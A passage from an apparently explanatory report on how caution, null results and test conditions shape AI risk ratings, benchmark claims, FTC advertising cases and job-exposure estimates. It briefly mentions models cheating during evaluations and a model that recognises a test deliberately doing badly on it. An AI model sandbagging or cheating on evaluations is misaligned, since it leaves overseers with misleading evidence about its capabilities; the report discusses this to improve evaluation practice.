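Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 percent, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

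Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made a more practical objection. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists take similar risks long before they have a probability to report, when they choose methods, classify data and adopt background assumptions. Each choice could be a mistake that affects other people, but decision-makers usually don't know about these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences.

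Her main example was a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to judge from slides of rat livers which growths were tumours. Different experts examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. An expert who treats every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxins look safer than they are, and one who treats them all as tumours will make dioxins look more dangerous than they are.

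Hiding the dose from the pathologists wouldn't have fully solved this, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning. Douglas thought the pathologists therefore had to consider how their errors would affect public health and industry. In her view, values help decide how much evidence is enough but are never evidence themselves, so wanting stricter rules was no reason to count a growth as a tumour.

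AI testers make the same kinds of judgements when they decide whether a half-correct answer about a laboratory procedure counts as a success, when to stop improving the harness, and what to do with runs in which the model cheated. The percentage in a report depends on these decisions, so a developer can't give a regulator a neutral number and leave the judgements to them.

Jeffrey's division of labour still works reasonably well for the final step, because testers can report a best guess and a range without deciding how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For the earlier steps, they can score borderline cases both ways and show how much the result changes, as METR did when it calculated Sol's time horizon under three treatments of cheating. If the conclusion is the same each time, nobody needs to settle the value judgments behind the scoring. Steele's *The scientist qua policy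 advisor makes value judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because public decisions differ from private ones.

An AI developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through delayed sales and extra work, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss. The developer's cost ratio will therefore tend to be lower than the public's, even if its estimates are honest.

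### How caution compounds

Risk estimates often multiply several uncertain factors. For example, the number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes times the success rate per attempt. If the best guesses are 100 attackers, 10 attempts each and a 1 percent success rate, the estimate is 10 successful attacks.

Suppose a cautious analyst uses the 95th percentile for each factor, and each 95th percentile is three times the best guess. The result is 300 × 30 × 3 percent, or 270 attacks. This estimate is far more extreme than a 95th percentile, even though each factor is set at its own 95th percentile.

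To see why, suppose the factors are independent and equally uncertain, and that each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. (A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so this is only an approximation, but it works well enough for low rates.) Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. Let σ be the standard deviation of each logarithm. The 95th percentile of each is 1.645σ above its median, so three of them add up to 4.935σ. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or about 1.732σ. The combined figure is therefore

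4.935σ / 1.732σ ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The true 95th percentile of the product is 6.7 times the best guess instead of 27 times, or 67 attacks instead of 270.

An analyst who chose the 95th percentile because underestimating was 19 times as bad as overestimating has now acted as if the ratio were about 450 to 1. This can happen unintentionally when a tester rounds up a success rate, a manager adds a margin for future tools, and a regulator adds another for unknown attackers, each unaware of the others' adjustments.

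The effect is weaker when the factors rise and fall together. For instance, a new jailbreak that spreads online could increase both the number of attackers and their success rate. If all three factors moved in perfect step, multiplying their 95th percentiles would give the 95th percentile of the product. The effect is also weaker when one factor is much more uncertain than the others, because that factor then accounts for most of the uncertainty.

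The remedy is to apply caution once, at the end. An analyst can specify a distribution for each factor, have a computer draw a random value from each and multiply them together, repeat this thousands of times, and then use the percentile of the results that suits the decision. The draws should reflect any link between the factors.

### Upper bounds and best guesses in toxicology

Regulators of toxic chemicals have argued for decades about whether estimates should be cautious or unbiased. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually uses "high-end" values, at around the 90th percentile or above, for a chemical's hazard or people's exposure to it, according to *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, a staff paper from a review that began in 2003. The EPA's standard measure of the cancer risk from inhaling a carcinogen is also an upper bound.

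But according to the same review, the agency's programmes typically give decision-makers a central estimate as well as an upper bound. For rules on drinking water, Congress requires the agency to specify the expected or central estimate of risk for each group of people, along with the appropriate upper or lower bounds. This comes close to what Jeffrey recommended, since a reader for whom errors have different consequences can choose a different point in the range.

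Congress has also written some safety margins into law, such as an additional tenfold margin for certain pesticide residues on food to protect infants and children. Whether ten is the right number is debatable, but the margin and who chose it are public.

The agency's approach to pesticides shows how cautious conditions can remove the need to report a cautious estimate. When its data clearly overestimate people's exposure, as some data on workers do, it may regulate at the 70th or 80th percentile of estimated exposure. When the data are close to people's real exposure, as some data on diet are, it may regulate as high as the 99.9th percentile. Similarly, if an AI developer's testers assumed a much more capable attacker than the one the decision concerns, a central estimate of their results might already be cautious enough.

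Industry critics accused the EPA of relying on worst-case assumptions that could overstate risks by several orders of magnitude. They wanted officials to choose the margin of safety, rather than have it built into the scientific assessment. Other critics thought the agency underestimated risk because it assessed chemicals one at a time, although people encounter many together. Both complaints could be correct, since an assessment can be too cautious about each chemical and still leave out their combined effect.

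Some of the dispute was about how cautious assumptions compound. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), an article about the American programme for cleaning up contaminated land, argues that the EPA overshot a reasonable goal by combining too many cautious assumptions in its guidance. The goal was that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the exposed population should face a cancer risk above the target, but the guidance required clean-ups to achieve far more than that. In its *Summary Response to Public Comments* on later cancer guidelines, the agency described the combined caution of its default assumptions as a continuing concern.

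The agency's staff generally disagreed that combining high-end values led to unreasonable estimates. They pointed out that they often mix high-end and central values so that the result stays within the upper part of the real range. They also cited a 1994 National Research Council review that found little evidence that the agency's estimates were much higher than reasonable prudence would produce. The critics' arithmetic was roughly right, though. They claimed that combining two 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th percentile and that combining three gives one above the 99.9th. If the factors are lognormal, independent and equally uncertain, the results fall at about the 99.0th and 99.8th percentiles. The dispute was mainly about whether the agency really combined its assumptions this way, which depends on the details of each assessment.

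### Precautionary ratings of AI models

AI developers also act on possible dangers before confirming them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry without definite evidence that it could give novices meaningful help. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026 treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it rated the model Critical the next month.

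Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, called ASL-3 protections. It had not yet determined whether the model needed them, but it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule out the risks they address.

The threshold rule supports this way of deciding. If leaving out necessary protections is 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, a developer should add them even when there is only a 2 percent chance that they are necessary. But "this model is High" is a capability claim, while "we are treating this model as High" combines a much weaker capability claim with a judgement about how bad each error would be. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the developer thought the chance was 2 percent or 90 percent.

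Cautious ratings are especially likely to mislead forecasters. Someone who measured the time between OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity and its first Critical one would conclude that models had advanced a whole level in about seven months. But if GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model rated High, was actually below that level, the interval reflects changes in OpenAI's suspicions as well as improvements in its models.

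Upper bounds can hide progress too. Suppose the best guess of a model family's success rate rises from 20 to 35 percent in a year, while better tests shrink the margin above it from 25 points to 10. The upper bound is 45 percent in both years, so a forecaster who saw only that figure would see no change. Anyone following a trend needs central estimates made the same way each time.

False alarms also damage a developer's credibility. If a developer takes precautions with 50 models that each have a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, about 49 of the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this is still the right policy, because 49 false alarms do less harm than one miss. But customers and politicians may see a long series of mistakes and ignore the next warning. Publishing the probability with each precaution would at least let people check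 whether the developer's 2 percent warnings come true about 2 percent of the time.

Precautions also delay benefits. When a false alarm leads a developer to withhold a model, defenders fix fewer security flaws and scientists finish their research later. If these losses are large enough to lower the ratio from 99 to 9, the developer should act only when the probability is above 10 percent. The ratio also depends on the precaution. Extra monitoring causes little loss and may be worthwhile at a probability of 1 percent, while withholding a model may require a much higher probability.

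### What a null result is worth

To use the threshold rule, a developer has to turn test results into a probability that the model is unsafe. This is hardest when the tests found nothing. A null result is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have produced a different result. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of a null result if the model is unsafe by its chance if the model is safe. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence. Multiplying the original odds that the model is unsafe by the ratio gives the new odds.

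Kaur calculates how much evidence of safety a benchmark of 520 prompts provides if none of them leads to a harmful output. Suppose a model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent is unsafe and one with a rate of 0.05 percent is acceptable. The unsafe model would produce no harmful outputs on the benchmark 59 percent of the time, and the acceptable one 77 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability that the model is unsafe only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

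The same clean result is much stronger evidence when the harm is more common. The last column of the table shows how many clean prompts a regulator would need if they started from even odds and considered an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay.

| Harm rates compared | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Probability of "unsafe", starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
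|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |

Kaur uses these results to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Benchmarks can be quite informative about common harms, but no benchmark of a practical size is enough for very rare harms, so developers need other kinds of evidence for those.

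One harmful output in 520 can be evidence that a model is safe, depending on the rates being compared. If an unsafe model produces harmful outputs 0.1 percent of the time and a safe one 0.05 percent, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, which is modest evidence that the model is unsafe. At rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, an unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so seeing only one is evidence for the safer rate.

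A test that finds no harmful outputs also puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If 520 independent prompts produce none, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. This limit is more useful than "we observed no harmful outputs", but it still allows thousands of harmful answers to a million such prompts.

These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent test. Benchmarks often include many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones. The limit also applies only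 to requests like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't limit how often attackers will succeed unless there is some reason to think their requests are similar.

#### Positive controls

A skilled tester can get more evidence from a few attempts than a benchmark can from thousands of prompts, but only if the tester's method would work on a dangerous model. To check this, testers need to try the same method on a positive control, a model they already know has the capability, and record how often they succeed.

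Suppose a team spends two weeks trying to get a model to complete a simulated attack, and the model fails. If the same method succeeds 90 percent of the time on a model known to be capable, and never seems to succeed when the capability is absent, the failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the method succeeds only 5 percent of the time on the capable model, the ratio is 0.95, and the team has learned almost nothing. The report of the failure could look identical in both cases. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish these success rates.

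In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, both gpt-oss and the more advanced o3 failed every unaided attack on the simulated networks, so o3 couldn't serve as a positive control. Both models may have been incapable, or the harness may have been too weak to bring out what they could do. If another model or a human expert had completed an attack with the same tools, that would have partly ruled out the second explanation.

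A high success rate on the control isn't enough if the method also reports harm in acceptable models. In one of Kaur's examples, a method reports harm in 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones. A null result from this method has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, compared with 0.11 if the rates were 90 and 10 percent. Testers also have to count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting again, ideally with a different expert.

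The same reasoning applies to trials with people. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success, and it found no statistically significant effect. If the trial had the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive, the likelihood ratio of that result for a doubling versus no effect is about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 percent. This calculation uses only the fact that the main result wasn't significant, and the trial's other measures add some information.

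Even a good positive control may not match the model being tested. The control may respond to prompts that don't suit the tested model, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it. In either case, the success rate on the control would make the null result seem more reliable than it is.

Suppose a developer starts with a 10 percent probability that its model has a dangerous skill, and that a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, so precautions are justified when the probability is above 1 percent. After a null result from the method that succeeds 90 percent of the time on the control, the probability falls to 1.1 percent, which still justifies precautions. A second, independent null result would reduce it to about 0.1 percent, and the developer could release the model without them. With the method that succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the first null result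 would leave the probability at about 9.5 percent, and the developer would need more than 40 further null results to get below the threshold.

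## What does a product claim promise an ordinary user?

Overestimating a model's ability is usually the safer error when a developer is planning safety precautions, but in an advertisement it leads customers to pay for results they won't get. Customers need to know how well a product works under typical-user conditions, meaning the settings, skill and effort that ordinary users bring to it. When developers launch models, they mostly report benchmark scores, which often come from more favorable conditions than those.

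### What a launch benchmark may assume

Many models let the user choose the level of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index when SpaceXAI released the model in August 2026. That score was in line with GPT-5.6 Sol's and two points below Claude Opus 5's, with both rivals at their maximum effort settings.

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* gives an index score only for the highest of the model's four effort settings. A customer who uses a lower setting to save time or money therefore has no score for the product as they use it. Scores can differ greatly between settings, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.

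The subscription price can matter too. When Grok 4 came out, the regular version cost $30 a month, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. A $300 version added research tools and multiple agents working together. A $30 subscriber couldn't learn much about the regular version from a score achieved with the $300 one.

A launch benchmark may assume up to six advantages that a customer lacks.

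| In the test | For an ordinary customer |
|---|---|
| The highest effort setting | A faster or cheaper setting |
| The most expensive subscription | A free or basic plan |
| Special tools, such as a harness built for the test | Only the tools in the product |
| Many attempts, with the best one counted | One answer, and perhaps no way to tell whether it is right |
| Prompts written by experts | A short question that may leave out something important |
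| A version that isn't on sale | The public version, with its safeguards |

Customers also sometimes have advantages that the test lacks. They know their own circumstances, and they can ask a follow-up question or correct a misunderstanding. A benchmark score therefore isn't a reliable upper limit on what customers will achieve. Finding out how well they do requires observing them as they use the product.

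### How advertising law fills in missing conditions

Advertisers left out inconvenient conditions long before AI, and the law has ways of dealing with this. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Free Press (2026), a campaign group, explains in a comment to the agency that the FTC has to show that a claim was material and "likely to mislead customers acting reasonably under the circumstances." The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim deceived any particular customer.

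Under this test, an advertisement means what a reasonable customer would take it to mean, even if a narrower reading would make it true. A shop owner who reads that a tool is "98 percent accurate" will assume the figure applies to the kind of work shop owners do. If the company measured accuracy on a different kind of work, the advertisement can mislead even though the measurement was correct.

Arnold & Porter's *How Brands Can Build FTC Compliance Into AI Marketing Campaigns* (2026) explains that a company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, such as a success rate, before publishing it. This applies even if an influencer or an AI tool wrote the claim.

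Under the FTC's guides on endorsements, a testimonial about one customer's results generally implies that other customers can expect similar results. If the advertiser can't support that implication, it should disclose what customers can generally expect. Suppose a company's video shows an experienced programmer using its chatbot to build a working app in ten minutes. Even if the video is accurate, beginners could reasonably conclude that they could do the same.

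If a capability claim doesn't specify who gets a result and how, these rules treat it as a claim about ordinary customers using the product in the ordinary way. An advertiser that has evidence only for other conditions must disclose those conditions clearly.

### The Workado case

The FTC applied this reasoning to AI in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the tool could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI system had written a text. Workado also said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries and worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. A subscription cost $49 a month, and the main customers were marketers, students and other writers.

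Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind the tool. They made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. Workado used only the academic result and did no testing of its own on marketing text.

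| Figure | What it measured | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Share of all texts classified correctly, as Workado advertised | Academic |
| 74.5% | Share of all texts classified correctly, in the best result | Non-academic, by people and AI |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written texts detected | Non-academic, by AI only |

The last two figures are easy to confuse. The 74.5 percent covers both human-written and AI-written texts, whereas the 53.2 percent covers only AI-written texts. If the test had equal numbers of each and both figures came from the same run, the model must have classified 95.8 percent of the human-written texts correctly, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5.

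Under those assumptions, the tool would miss a lot of AI writing and seldom flag human writing, but its flags still wouldn't be very reliable. An editor who checked 100 articles, 20 of them AI-written, could expect it to flag about 11 of those 20 and 3 of the other 80, so about 3 of the 14 flagged articles would be human-written.

An FTC press release gave the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53 percent, but the complaint reports up to 74.5 percent for accuracy and 53.2 percent for detecting AI-written text. The press release attached a real measurement to the wrong conditions, as Workado's claim did, though Workado's claim was much further from the truth.

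Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the order's terms. Workado can't make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence of sufficient "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also describe that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim, so customers can see what kind of text a percentage is based on.

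The order doesn't ban claims of high accuracy. Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) interprets the FTC as alleging that Workado should have limited its claim to academic writing. "98.3 percent accurate on research abstracts" would probably have been acceptable, but it would have given marketers much less reason to pay $49 a month for the product.

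### The FTC's approach in late 2026

The FTC has become less willing to pursue some AI cases since it proposed the Workado settlement in April 2025. In his AI Action Plan that July, President Trump told the agency to review its past orders and try to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose service generated customer reviews, because it found the alleged facts didn't show a violation. But in the same announcement, it promised to keep acting against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI".

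Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* calls the result a "dual approach". The FTC has cut back enforcement over AI products' capabilities, but it still pursues false claims about those capabilities. Workado's claim was of that kind, so the FTC still appears to use the reasoning from that case.

Two cases from 2026 support this reading. In March, Air AI settled FTC charges that it had misled small businesses about how well its services performed and how much money the businesses would earn, as reported in the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an "AI-powered" marketing service. Neither case was about the difference between a benchmark and ordinary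 use, so they are weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat a launch score that is accurate but unrepresentative.

In July 2026, the agency also published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which mainly concerns companies that steer a model's answers away from accuracy without telling users. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the agency assumes in the proposal that consumers expect accurate answers unless a company discloses otherwise, and cites one developer's finding that consumers accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Comments closed on 31 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* lists the proposal as still in consultation.

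That 90 percent figure also matters for launch benchmarks. If customers rarely check an answer, a score that counts the best of several attempts is a poor guide to what they will get.

The US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division (NAD), has come closer to addressing unrepresentative tests. Legal 500 describes its September 2026 decision about AI hearing aids made by Starkey. Starkey had advertised "better hearing all around" based on a study in which more than 40 percent of respondents had no preference between hearing aids. The NAD allows an unqualified preference claim only when that share is at most 20 percent. Starkey agreed to change or drop the claims the NAD had criticised.

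Starkey had also used an AI tool to test its product. The NAD said that companies need to validate such tests for the specific claim, especially when the claim is about real-life benefits to consumers. In another case, the NAD rejected a broad claim that an AI product was "proven" to work. It accepted a narrower claim that the product had produced a specific percentage result in a particular community, which gave some of the conditions behind the result and had evidence that matched them.

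### What half of customers get

British advertising regulators faced a similar problem with broadband. Two customers who buy the same service can get very different speeds, depending on factors such as their distance from the telephone exchange and how many other people are online. Until 2018, a company could advertise a speed of "up to" some number if at least 10 percent of its customers could get it, so as many as 90 percent might never get it.

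The UK rule on broadband speed claims changed on 23 May 2018, as the Advertising Standards Authority announced in *Major change to broadband speed claims in ads*. Companies should now advertise a speed that at least half of customers can get at peak time, and call it "average". *Broadband speed claims*, guidance from CAP and BCAP, the committees that write the UK's advertising codes, defines peak time as 8 to 10 pm.

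Suppose a company has ten customers whose peak-time speeds are 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 25, 40 and 76 megabits per second. The old rule would let it advertise "up to 76", because one customer in ten gets that speed. Under the new rule, the highest number it can advertise is 16, which is much closer to what a new customer is likely to get.

An AI company could follow the same rule by advertising the success rate that at least half of its customers reach on the plan it is selling. It would have to choose tasks that customers bring, just as the broadband rule uses the hours when many of them are online. Success would be harder to measure than broadband speed, which can be measured automatically, because the company would have to decide what counts as a good answer and find out what customers did with it.

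### The public and medical chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement for medical advice. In late 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two written scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

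Three doctors developed the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, the control group, could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

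The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded no more than about 48 percent of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

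#### Where the accuracy went

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out how often the models had suggested a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

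On average, the three models named relevant conditions 94.9 percent of the time when given the full scenario and about 69 percent of the time in conversation with participants. Participants named relevant conditions in their final answers under 34.5 percent of the time. Much of the first drop seems to come from information participants left out. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

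The second drop came when participants had to choose between suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than among the suggestions they had to choose from.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the right advice, to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

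Model rankings might also change once people are involved. Command R+ scored lowest at identifying medical conditions when tested alone and highest when people used it. The differences between models when people used them were small enough to be chance, but a buyer still can't assume that the best model on a benchmark will be the best for patients.

#### Why cheaper tests missed it

Scores on standard medical exam questions didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly reached the 60 percent that a human needs to pass. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition, while people using it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time.

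The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model told to play a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores for naming conditions on each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores. This illustrates why the NAD wants companies to validate AI-based tests before relying on them.

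#### Which claims the figures support

The 94.9 percent figure supports the claim that these models can usually name a relevant condition from a complete written description of a common illness. This result would be useful to a company building software that collects a full medical history before the model suggests anything. The company would still need to test whether patients give the software a complete history.

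The figures of under 34.5 and 44.2 percent support a claim about members of the public using a general chatbot on their own, so they are the better guide for a health service deciding whether to send patients to such a chatbot.

Neither set of figures supports an advertisement that says "our chatbot helps you understand your symptoms". "Helps" means that people do better with the chatbot than without it, so the evidence has to include people who didn't use it. In this study, those people did better at naming conditions than the chatbot users did, and about equally well at choosing what to do.

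The study's conditions also differ from ordinary use. Participants were reading about an illness rather than experiencing one, and real patients might try harder or panic. They used the researchers' chat window, not the companies' apps. The models are also now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether that will help real users.

### Objections to typical-user figures

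Changes in typical users are a reason to date a product claim and repeat the user study, though a company could object that users change too quickly to measure. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time people had more experience with chatbots and better models to use. An old study may well be unfair to a new product, but an exam score doesn't become evidence about patients just because the last study of patients is out of date.

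Repeating such a study needn't be very expensive, and a company that can afford to train a language model can afford it. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, though researchers' and doctors' time must have added much more.

The typical result may be of little use to skilled buyers. A hospital with its own software engineers wants to know what they could achieve with expert prompts, special tools and the highest effort setting. If sellers could publish only the typical figure, that hospital might reject a model that would serve it well. Sellers can solve this by publishing both the typical figure and the higher one from expert use, with the conditions for each. The higher figure is misleading mainly when it appears alone in advertising aimed at everyone.

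Typical figures can also hide groups of customers who do badly. The advertised broadband speed in the example would still be 16 if the five slowest customers got almost nothing. An average can hide them too, for example when most of the customers who rarely succeed are writing in a second language.

As a partial remedy, the broadband regulators considered having advertisements give the range of speeds from the 20th to the 80th percentile of customers. In the example, that would be roughly 10 to 25 megabits per second. A range shows that results vary, but it leaves out the customers with the slowest speeds and doesn't identify them.

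Even the choice of peak time favours some customers over others. According to research submitted to CAP during the consultation, only 3 percent of people who worked from home were busiest online between 8 and 10 pm. For AI products, separate figures for important groups, such as people with little experience of chatbots, would be more useful than a range. Producing those figures requires larger studies, because each group has to be big enough to give a reliable result.

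### A launch claim with its conditions

Artificial Analysis announced that Grok 4.6 "scores 61" on its index, "joining the frontier in line with GPT-5.6 Sol". A developer could quote this accurately in an advertisement, and many readers would take it to mean that the product they were about to buy would work about as well for them as its best rivals. A version for ordinary customers would give the date, the setting and the settings of the rival models, and would make clear that the test didn't involve customers:

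In August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the highest of its four effort settings. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar score and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, both at their maximum settings. We have no index scores for Grok 4.6's three lower settings, where it may do worse. The index tests models on set tasks with no customers involved, so it doesn't show how often a model will answer your own questions correctly.

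## What do estimates of jobs exposed to language models assume?

Product claims describe what customers get now, but estimates of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI usually look further ahead, to what workers could do with language models if they had suitable software and used it well. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the most widely used estimates of this kind, and a later version appeared in *Science* in 2024. The title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like printing or the steam engine. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

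The best-known result of "GPTs are GPTs" is that language models could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19 percent. These figures come from labels that people and GPT-4 gave to written descriptions of tasks, not from anyone doing the tasks with a model.

### How the exposure labels work

The descriptions come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for a casino worker. It also lists 2,087 broader activities that different occupations share. Human raters labelled the activities and some of the tasks, while GPT-4 labelled every task. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people experienced in reviewing OpenAI models' answers. They knew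 the models well but were mostly unfamiliar with the occupations.

For each task, the raters judged whether access to a language model would cut the time needed by at least half, with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise in the job, using OpenAI's most powerful model. They also had to assume that the model could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year except what the user supplied.

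There are three main labels:

- E0 (no exposure): the model wouldn't halve the time, or it would lower the quality.
- E1 (direct exposure): the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, would at least halve the time.
- E2 (exposure with added software): the model alone wouldn't halve the time, but software built on top of it could. This includes tools for reading and creating images.

An occupation's score depends on how the E2 tasks count. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 3 are E1, 8 are E2 and 9 are E0. The paper's three measures give:

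E1 = 3/20 = 15 percent

E1 + 0.5 E2 = (3 + 4)/20 = 35 percent

E1 + E2 = (3 + 8)/20 = 55 percent

The first and last figures are shares of tasks, but the 35 percent is a weighted score that doesn't correspond to any set of 7 tasks. Counting each E2 task as half allows for the extra investment that the software would need, but doesn't measure that investment. A weight of a quarter would give a score of 25 percent, and three quarters would give 45 percent.

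A score of 55 percent is the share of tasks that are exposed, not the share of work that would disappear. If all 20 tasks take equally long and the technology exactly halves the time for 11 of them, the worker saves 27.5 percent of their time. With the model alone, the saving is 7.5 percent. Real tasks take different amounts of time, and the scores don't account for this, although some scores count an occupation's core tasks double. Eloundou and colleagues admit that leaving out the importance of tasks produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

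### One set of labels, three headlines

The choice of measure has an enormous effect on the results for the whole workforce.

| Measure | Average over tasks, human raters | Average over tasks, GPT-4 | Workers in occupations scoring about half or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| E1 + 0.5 E2 | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The same paper lets someone report that 3 percent of workers have jobs that are mostly exposed, or that 49 percent do, depending on whether they want a small number or a large one. The 3 percent figure is for a chatbot by itself, while the 49 percent figure also includes all the software that the raters thought people could build around it.

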